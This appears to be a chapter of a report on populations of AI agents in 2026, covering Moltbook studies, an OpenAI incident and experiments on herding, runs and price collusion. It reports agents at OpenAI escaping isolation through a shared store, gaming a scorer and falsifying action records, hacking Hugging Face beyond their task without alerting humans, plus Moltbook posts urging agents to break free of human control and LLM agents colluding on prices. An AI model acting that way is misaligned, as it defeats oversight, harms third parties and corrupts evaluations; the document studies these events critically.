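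The obvious remedy is to make each car able to reach a safe place without outside help. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated cars to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves, according to the Phoenix commentary. Reaching a safe place is harder than stopping, because the car has to find a lay-by or side street when its information may be incomplete. If a hundred cars all chose the same lay-by, they would also need a way to share it.

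## January to August 2026: an agents-only social network and an unplanned collective at OpenAI

In 2026, researchers were able to study two large populations of software agents that exchanged messages. Nobody had set up either population to test cooperation. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January, tens of thousands of agents posted about religion, consciousness and the end of humanity, but they hardly ever held a conversation. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and divided up work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

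### How an agent posts on Moltbook

Agents usually reached Moltbook through OpenClaw, open-source software for running a language-model agent with a lasting identity and a schedule. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies a second file that explains how to use the site and suggests topics. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals, which for Moltbook are at least four hours. The agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant until the next round. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) calls this cycle the agent's heartbeat.

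An owner can also tell the agent to post at any time, on any subject. Readers can't tell from a post whether the owner chose the topic. For a few days, people could post without an agent because Moltbook had left its database unsecured. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found anyone could use this gap to post under any agent's name.

### 1.5 million registrations and 27,269 agents

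Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. According to Li, the security company Wiz found from the exposed database that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per person. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register, so a short program could create thousands.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied a public archive of the site's first nine days, up to 5 February. The archive contained 27,269 agents, less than 2% of the claimed number, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The number of independent participants was lower still, because about 14% of the agents showed signs of sharing an owner with others, such as numbered names or identical posts. In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times.

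Li collected data for almost the same days and found fewer posts (91,792) but more comments (405,707), from 22,020 agents. Each collection therefore probably missed some posts or comments, so small differences between the studies mean little.

### Many comments, few conversations

A tie between two agents is reciprocal if each has responded to something the other wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1% of 148,273 ties were reciprocal. Li counted only comments on posts and found 1.09%, compared with a typical 20% to 30% in human social networks.

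Threads were also shallow. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, 88.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four replies deep. Nearly half the site's topic communities became inactive within an hour of their creation. The typical post received its first comment within 16 seconds, so a lack of readers was not the reason.

This is partly because an agent that wakes every few hours and reads the newest posts rarely meets the same agent twice. Li found that 86% of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with few votes, and that under 1% came from one agent mentioning another by name.

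A few accounts also distorted the averages. Four wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all the comments in Li's data, almost all on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four with a script. These comments probably lowered the measured reciprocity too, because an account that comments on thousands of agents' posts creates thousands of one-way ties.

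### Persuasion, injected instructions and warnings

Zhang and colleagues searched the archive for text typical of attacks and found 15,915 cases, about 4% of all content. Of these, 61.5% were API injection, which targets the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Social engineering, or manipulation by persuasion, made up 31.9%. A typical example urged agents to awaken and break free from human control. Prompt injection, or planted instructions, made up 3.7%.

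Social engineering was therefore much more common than prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues also call it more effective, mainly because posts containing attacks had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. But the top four posts, all social engineering, had 2.8 million points in total. Those four would account for at least 174 points of the 309-point average, even if all 15,915 cases were separate posts.

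The vote counts are suspect because the top post had 730,718 upvotes, or 27 for every agent in the archive, and another popular post explained a flaw that allowed repeated voting. Three of the four top posts came from accounts that Li identified as part of the flood. The scores may therefore reflect vote-rigging by one person more than agents being persuaded. Replies are better evidence of how agents reacted. Of the replies to attacks, 4.9% went along with them, 7.5% warned about or reported them, and 17% discussed the post as philosophy.

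*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) classed 18.4% of 39,026 posts as likely to prompt action because they contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to". These posts drew more replies with cautions such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" than other posts did, which suggests some mutual restraint without a moderator. However, a keyword search can't distinguish a useful warning from a stock phrase, and the paper had no data on whether any agent carried out the instructions or heeded the warnings.

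### Telling owners from agents by rhythm

Li tried to separate the agents that ran on their own from those whose owners told them what to post. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will prompt it at odd times. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours. The average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is 0.35 hours and the CoV is about 0.1. Another agent posts after gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which also average 4 hours but have a CoV of about 1.4. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as unclear.

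Only 7,807 agents had the three posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and the rest were unclear. Irregular agents more often belonged to owners with no followers on X, and their posts were more promotional, as Li expected. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on the site peaked during North American and European working hours, an independent sign of human involvement.

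One objection is that the heartbeat sets when an agent reads, but the agent may not post each time. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, the gaps between its posts have a CoV of √(1 − p). Without any human prompting, an agent with a 50% chance of posting at each waking would score 0.71, and one with a 20% chance would score 0.89. Skipped turns can move an autonomous agent into the unclear range, but they shouldn't push it above 1 if it has posted many times, which supports Li's upper threshold.

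The site's outage causes a more serious problem. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February. Li describes a gap of 44 hours, but the times given are about 68 hours apart. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 68 has a CoV of 1.9, so the method would label it as human-prompted even if it was regular apart from the outage. Li mentions no correction for this when describing the calculation.

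The same problem weakens Li's main check on the method. After the restart, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with about 37% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first. But any agent that had posted before the breakdown had one very long gap in its record, and that gap alone could have made it count as irregular.

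### Where six viral stories began

Li then traced six stories that had spread far beyond Moltbook to the first agent that posted about each:

| Story | Posting rhythm of the first agent |
|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | irregular |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | very irregular |
| Promotion of cryptocurrencies | very irregular |
| Manifestos against humanity | unclear (CoV 0.88) |
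| A secret language for agents | too few posts to classify |
| Affectionate posts about "my human" | too few posts to classify |

Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, since none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The table alone is weak support for this, because only four of the first posters could be classified, and four agents picked at random from the classified group would include no autonomous one 29% of the time (0.735⁴). The agent that first posted a manifesto against humanity, the most alarming of the six stories, had about the CoV expected of an autonomous agent with a 20% chance of posting each time it wakes.

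Other evidence supports this conclusion. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, traced several of the most shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The share of posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% before the breakdown to 0.14% after it, as one would expect if such posts depended on owners who did not bother to reconnect. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. People therefore played a large part in the stories that frightened readers, though one cannot tell from the timing of posts how large it was.

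### What remains of the "emergent society"

Zhang and colleagues report that agents developed governments, economies and religions within three to five days. Their evidence is mostly keyword counts, such as 99,952 mentions of governance, but agents can write about governance without forming a government. Crustafarianism, the best-known of these religions, had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one post in 900.

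The evidence does show that Moltbook agents with thousands of different owners read and answered each other's posts very quickly and copied popular themes and phrases. Some warned others about risky instructions. Only 0.47% of posts were hostile to humans, while 9.9% were friendly to them. But there is little evidence that agents divided up work, kept agreements or relied on one another. The closest documented coordination was between accounts that probably belonged to one person.

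### Impossible tasks and a shared channel

The agents at OpenAI had a practical reason to communicate. In early July 2026 the company gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness could not lead to the flag, so those tasks were impossible.

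Two researchers from the AI research group METR and one from Redwood Research, a similar organisation, later investigated the incident. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards.

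Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one of them left a request for help there, and others found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined.

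Agents made this discovery more than once. They had used the same store as a message board in June, and their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the store two days later, which erased the old messages. Agents built at least two new boards within about two days of the restart, apparently without knowing about each other's.

The agents had different tasks, but one program scored all their answers, so a trick that worked on it for one agent would work for every agent with an impossible task. This gave the agents a common objective and made a discovery worth sharing even with an agent working on something else.

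### Assignments, conventions and volunteers

The agent that started the board had little of its computing budget left. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first gave it its notes. The second agent then began giving out work, including hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the second agent.

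It was never the only manager. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and 5% two days later, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that received a job often split it and passed on the parts, as contractors could in Smith's Contract Net of 1980. Nobody at OpenAI had designed this arrangement, which resembles the hybrid topology that Kim and colleagues found required a very large number of messages.

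Shared files soon caused problems, so the agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to control who could change what. When one shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown for vetoes, received none and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules failed in other cases. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, and another found that someone had overwritten work it had placed on hold.

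Other conventions took several attempts. When the list of messages became too long to read easily, one agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with secret keys. At least 19 adopted the practice, though one acted on a signature without checking it. Within days, the agents had improvised partial solutions to the problems of identity and authority that A2A and the Agent Name Service address in advance.

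Some experiments were likely to end the run of whichever agent carried them out. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left or little hope of passing their own task. Recruiters sometimes pressured reluctant agents. One wanted to keep its remaining budget but apparently gave in after a recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Another volunteer announced a test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test.

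METR saw no sign of agents taking others' discoveries while withholding their own. In the laboratory tests, by contrast, capable agents often failed to share information even when sharing would not have disadvantaged them. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which could explain the difference, but the investigation did not cover training.

### How 700 agents joined an attack

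Agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find records there of how the scorer worked. On 11 July agents broke into its servers and gained access to private data. Fortune (2026) reported early on that they were looking for answers to the test. METR later found that the agents' more important motive was to learn about the scorer, since many of them already considered their tasks impossible.

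Within hours of the first success, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Few seem to have joined because they were ordered to. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like herding, though only controlled experiments can distinguish agents copying each other from agents acting for the same reason.

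Refusals were rare and mostly partial. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to data. A third vetoed the email as manipulation of a person, and the second agent obeyed. The veto system stopped that email, but hundreds of agents carried on with the break-in. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of them alerted one. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the authority.

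Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects an outside process but doesn't know which. Activity on the board then fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

OpenAI was not following any of this as it happened. The company missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

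### A false belief that cost four days

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they also worked on falsifying those records, mainly to deceive the scorer rather than people.

METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the calculated flag. Most of the work on the board, including the attack, was an attempt to get around the expected check.

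The agents drew this belief from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it spread to newcomers through the board. The first agent wrote in its notes for its successor that the scorer was strict. Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

Agents on the board did correct some other mistakes. When their software environments began restarting unexpectedly, one agent blamed a lack of memory, but others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Another predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, and agents abandoned the prediction when the wave did not come. They could correct these mistakes probably because many agents could observe a restart and report it. But an agent that submitted its answer stopped running and couldn't tell the others its score, so even with seventy thousand messages on the board,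 nobody there could check the belief they had failed to correct.

### What the investigators could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They focused on events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the investigators' report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

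They needed that access because the agents' records were too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens each. AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The assistants made mistakes, such as leaving out much of the data for one chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were describing. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. The investigators could not question the internal research model.

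The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because METR traced a sample of messages and estimates that its data cover more than 90% of what agents did on the board. The counts of motives are less reliable, because they depend on an AI model's reading of other models' reasoning and METR had little time to check them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. METR did not check OpenAI's claims. As the newsletter Platformer points out, no law required OpenAI to publish this much, so outsiders know about this population only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

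### Whether it was a "collective"

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme readings of the incident. In one, hundreds of agents founded a primitive civilisation with institutions and self-sacrifice. In the other, a company ran badly isolated software with too many privileges, and the rest is storytelling. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* takes the sceptical side and stresses that OpenAI was running a test and that nearly all the agents came from one model.

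In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) at first explained "swarm" as a grand name for one program that splits a job into smaller prompts. He added a correction on 1 September, after details from METR implied that OpenAI had started many hundreds of separate agents. The correction matters because, unlike an ordinary swarm, these agents had no designer assigning the parts.

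METR's report quotes exclamations such as "Wow huge distributed agent swarm" from the agents' private reasoning, but the journalist Mathew Ingram presents them as messages that agents posted to each other. The actual messages were mostly strings of abbreviations and task numbers that are hard for outsiders to understand. METR suggests that agents could understand them because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

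"Collective" is fair if it means that the agents managed dependencies between their activities, as in Malone and Crowston's definition. The messages show assignments, handovers, vetoes and shared files, which can be identified without knowing what the agents felt. The evidence for "sacrifice" and "altruism" is weaker, because these words describe what agents wrote, and the wording may only repeat patterns from the training data, as with the joke religion in *Project Sid*. METR also finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped. It allowed the agents to run some experiments that none could have run alone, but they never reached their goal.

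### Why one population coordinated and the other hardly did

The simplest explanation is that the agents on Moltbook did not need each other. An agent there could ignore every other post and lose nothing except votes. At OpenAI, a single discovery about the scorer could help hundreds of agents, and some experiments required one agent to take the risk and others to record the result. Because the agents depended on each other, they had a reason to write to particular partners. About 25,000 of their roughly 63,000 messages were addressed to someone, whereas Moltbook's agents almost never addressed each other by name.

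Time and memory also helped OpenAI's agents. Many of them worked for days without a break and could wait for a reply, while Moltbook's agents ran briefly every few hours. The OpenAI agents could also test much of what they were told by running it. On Moltbook, the main reward for a claim was votes, which were easy to fake.

The effect of the agents' shared model is harder to assess. Sharing a model may have helped them understand each other and settle on the same conventions, but it may also have led them to misread the ExploitGym paper in the same way. On Moltbook, agents had different owners and personalities, and owners could interrupt them at any time.

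The comparison is biased because METR studied only the agents that had found the board, while the Moltbook studies included thousands that posted once or twice. The models were also about six months apart, at a time of rapid improvement. A fairer test would give the same agents the same message board twice, once with a shared obstacle and once with unrelated tasks that each could solve alone. If they coordinated only in the first case, the obstacle would matter more than the model. If they coordinated in both, the training would be the more likely cause, and giving agents solvable tasks would not stop them from coordinating.

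## 2025 to autumn 2026: controlled experiments on herding, runs and shared errors

The records of OpenAI's agents could not fully show whether the agents were copying each other. Experimenters can find out by hiding the other agents' choices from each agent in one run, showing them in the next and comparing the results.

### What a thousand opinions are worth

Averaging many estimates, like majority voting, helps because one agent's error can cancel another's. Suppose n agents estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error has variance s², a measure of how widely errors spread, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together.

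The sum of the errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², with a contribution from each agent and from each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but doesn't change r, so the variance never drops below s²r. With s² = 1, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Variance, 10 agents | Variance, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that 1,000 are worth |
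|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1009 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.3007 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 0.793 | 0.7702 | 1.3 |

The square root of the variance is the typical size of an error. If each agent is typically off by €1, the average of 1,000 independent agents is off by about 3 cents. If the agents' errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the average of ten agents is off by 61 cents and the average of 1,000 is off by 55 cents, so adding 990 agents reduces the typical error by only 6 cents.

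The formula leaves out errors that never vary. If every agent always overvalues shares by €1, no number of agents will correct that.

### Why copies of a model err together

Because copies of one model share their training, they tend to find the same argument convincing and overlook the same detail. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide the variance of agents' errors into three parts. One part (m) comes from the model, another (e) from circumstances that all agents share, such as the news they read, and the last (i) from chance differences between individual agents. The correlations are then:

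- two agents on the same model: r = (m + e)/(m + e + i)
- two agents on different models: r = e/(m + e + i)

If m is 0.3, e is 0.2 and i is 0.5, two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and two agents on different models have a correlation of 0.2. Mixing models lowers the correlation, but it stays above zero as long as all the agents read the same news. The calculation assumes that different models share nothing from their training, which is too optimistic.

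*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. At that level, averaging all three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

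*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlations among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable. If three forecasters correctly give rain a 60% chance and the day stays dry, all three miss by the same amount.

Models' errors can be less correlated on other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65, so a second model would catch more of the first one's mistakes.

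Mixing different models seems to help least when the models are accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

An average correlation can also understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and measured how often every model in a group got the same question wrong. On one difficult test this happened 3.0% of the time, whereas a standard calculation from the average correlation predicted 0.5%. A gap remained when only one model per company was included. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few questions that every model got wrong,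 and the paper says this simple comparison overstates it.

Mixing models therefore does lower r in practice, but by less than a list of different suppliers would suggest.

### Better models in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues argue that improving each agent can make a whole market riskier. Better models usually have a smaller error variance (s²), but their errors may also be more correlated (r). If s² falls from 1 to 0.8 while r rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the variance that remains in a very large group rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If s² falls to 0.5 instead, with the same rise in r, the remaining variance drops to 0.25. The argument therefore depends on whether r rises by a larger factor than s² falls.

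To measure r, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each response that reacted to the gap between a share's price and its value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more alike they behaved. Capability explained about half the variation in similarity between pairs. On average, about half of a single model's variance remained even in a large group.

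Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, which Ross and colleagues take as evidence against diversifying across suppliers. This evidence is weak because only three of the 21 pairs were from the same company. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, but 21 pairs means that only seven were compared. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they provide less independent evidence for the link with capability than their number suggests.

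They then simulated a market for one share. In each simulation, some traders were agents all running on the same Claude or Gemini model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. The price stayed closer to the true value when agents replaced more of the random traders, so acting alike was useful in this market.

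In another version, every agent also read eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. A share worth 120 then seemed to be worth less than 100, and many agents sold when they should have bought. In a market with only agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, while all three models always traded in the right direction when the comments were neutral.

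The simulation gives stronger evidence that shared false information is dangerous than that more capable models are. Three models are too few to establish that capability made the outcome worse. The comments also explicitly told the agents to use the lower value, so part of the effect comes from agents following instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times and did not vary the number of agents, so they did not test the formula's prediction for larger groups in a market.

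Wang and Saxena found a similar weakness in other models. In every run of their simulated market with 400 agents, one false headline led the agents to sell their whole positions almost simultaneously, causing a crash. A trading pause modelled on the US exchanges' pause for large stocks never started in 300 runs. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the language model prevented the crash.

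### Music Lab with language models

The agents in these markets made the same errors because they had read the same thing. In herding, agents copy others' choices rather than judging independently. The best-known experiment on herding in people is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants chose from the same 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds", and in most worlds they could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Songs that took an early lead attracted more downloads, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

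In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a profile with demographic details and favourite genres. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. The agents acted one after another, and each recommendation raised a count that later agents in the same world might see.

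| Type of world | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | most recommended songs first, with counts |

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total, although no world had more than 1,440.

Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how far visible counts shifted each song's share of recommendations. If song i had share qᵢ in the independent world and pᵢ in a world with counts, the divergence is

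D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a 60–40 split gives a divergence (D) of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37, using natural logarithms. D therefore grows much faster than the shift in shares. The language models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but this does not mean that an agent was nine or four times as likely to copy.

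Early choices had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, when the most recommended songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent world did.

The human groups also corrected themselves over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, the ranking was closer to the independent ranking in the second half than in the first. Some language-model worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might still have produced a correction.

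The comparison with people is approximate because the songs were different, and people could sample as many as they wanted and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The comparison between worlds is much stronger because the worlds differed only in what the agents could see. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, they still herded, but less, which suggests that limited reading was only part of the cause.

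More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Ross and colleagues found that capable models act more alike. Both results can hold because the two experiments measured different things. A capable model may ignore a popularity count and still reach the same conclusion as other capable models. Hiding the counts would stop the herding, but capable models could still agree for other reasons.

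### Runs that nobody wanted

A bank can fail even if every depositor acts sensibly. It can't repay everyone at once, so anyone who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. Each withdrawal then makes waiting riskier for the rest.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested agents on this problem with a set of simulations called FRAIL. In the bank-run simulation, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to keep their money in the bank. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets early at a discount. If it sells an asset for 70% of its eventual value, each unit it pays out from the sale costs it 1.43 units of future income.

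In the debt rollover simulation, eight lenders decide at different times whether to extend a loan or demand repayment. In a third simulation, a crowdfunding project needs pledges from 14 of 15 investors.

Fu and colleagues ran each simulation five times with each of seven models, using the same model for every participant. The bank and the borrower could survive if the participants stayed, and nobody had told the agents to cause trouble, but 77% of the bank-run simulations and 83% of the debt-rollover simulations failed. The crowdfunding simulations failed only 23% of the time, probably because hesitating does less damage when investors get their money back.

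They then tried three remedies, each of which let agents make promises that the software enforced:

- **Paid commitments:** the bank offers a depositor extra money for promising to stay. The depositor can't leave early, and the bank pays only if it survives.
- **Central agreements:** the bank asks depositors to stay without paying them. Those who sign can see how much money the others have committed, and can leave after giving one round's notice.
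- **Participant-led coalitions:** depositors organise themselves. Members see each other's positions and can vote to show outsiders the total. They have to give notice before leaving and can't rejoin.

The borrower and its lenders, and the project's founder and investors, had equivalent options. The failure rates were:

| | No remedy | Paid commitments | Central agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
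| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payments worked less well for the bank and the borrower, which made few offers because each promised payment added to their debts. The free commitments spread faster, and a depositor that sees most of the money staying has less reason to withdraw. When more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less.

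The average for coalitions combines very different results across models. The bank survived all 25 runs with five of the models, but only one of ten with the two GPT models. A remedy that works for one population of agents may therefore fail for another.

Fu and colleagues set the bank's finances near the point where the participants' choices decide whether it fails, so 77% is not an estimate of how often a real bank would fail. With healthier finances and no remedy, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs, so the finances do not alone explain the failures.

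Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then used that probability to draw the decision at random, which may have added failures. A depositor that reported 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, but would never withdraw if the software always chose the likelier action. The remedies were also tested under ideal conditions, since no agent could break a promise or lie about how much others had committed.

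### Conventions and stubborn minorities

Depositors need to know what others will do, and a convention can make that predictable, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents can develop a convention without a leader.

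In each round, the software paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

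Some letters won more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference at the start. In a test with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. A preference for M appeared once they had a history of play. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose M 55% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, a neutral agent would have chosen M 45% of the time, but these agents chose it 85% of the time.

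Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. A more cautious description is that each agent had a bias in how it reacted to experience, which a test of its first move could not detect. Under either description, testing new agents one at a time would miss the problem.

They then added agents that always picked the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

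Critics objected that agreement in such a game is trivial, or that the models had learned about this well-known experiment in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that the uneven choice of letters and the tipping points are not trivial. The thresholds support them, because they varied more widely than the 10% to 40% that theoretical models mostly predict. But all the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the letters had no meaning. It might be much harder to get agents to switch if they had a reason to prefer one convention, such as a cheaper data format.

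### High prices without an agreement

Companies can also benefit from predicting each other, at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next round. The agents could not message each other, and the researchers told them to seek long-term profit without mentioning cooperation.

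If both products cost 1 to make, seller i's sales at price pᵢ are

qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Under this formula, both sellers earn more if they both charge a high price, but each can briefly earn even more by undercutting the other. In ordinary competition, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 34. If one cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns 41 until the other reacts. If both then drop to 1.47, the seller that cut its price first has gained 7 once but earns 12 less in each round after that.

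The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Agents told not to do anything that undermined profitability earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Agents reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Notes about undercutting the rival led it to set lower prices. Reasoning about avoiding price wars was therefore one cause, but probably not the only one, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

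The original experiment used GPT-4. In the August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds with GPT-5.2, with random variation in the market, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related pattern, in which agents choosing firms' quantities of several products divided the products between them.

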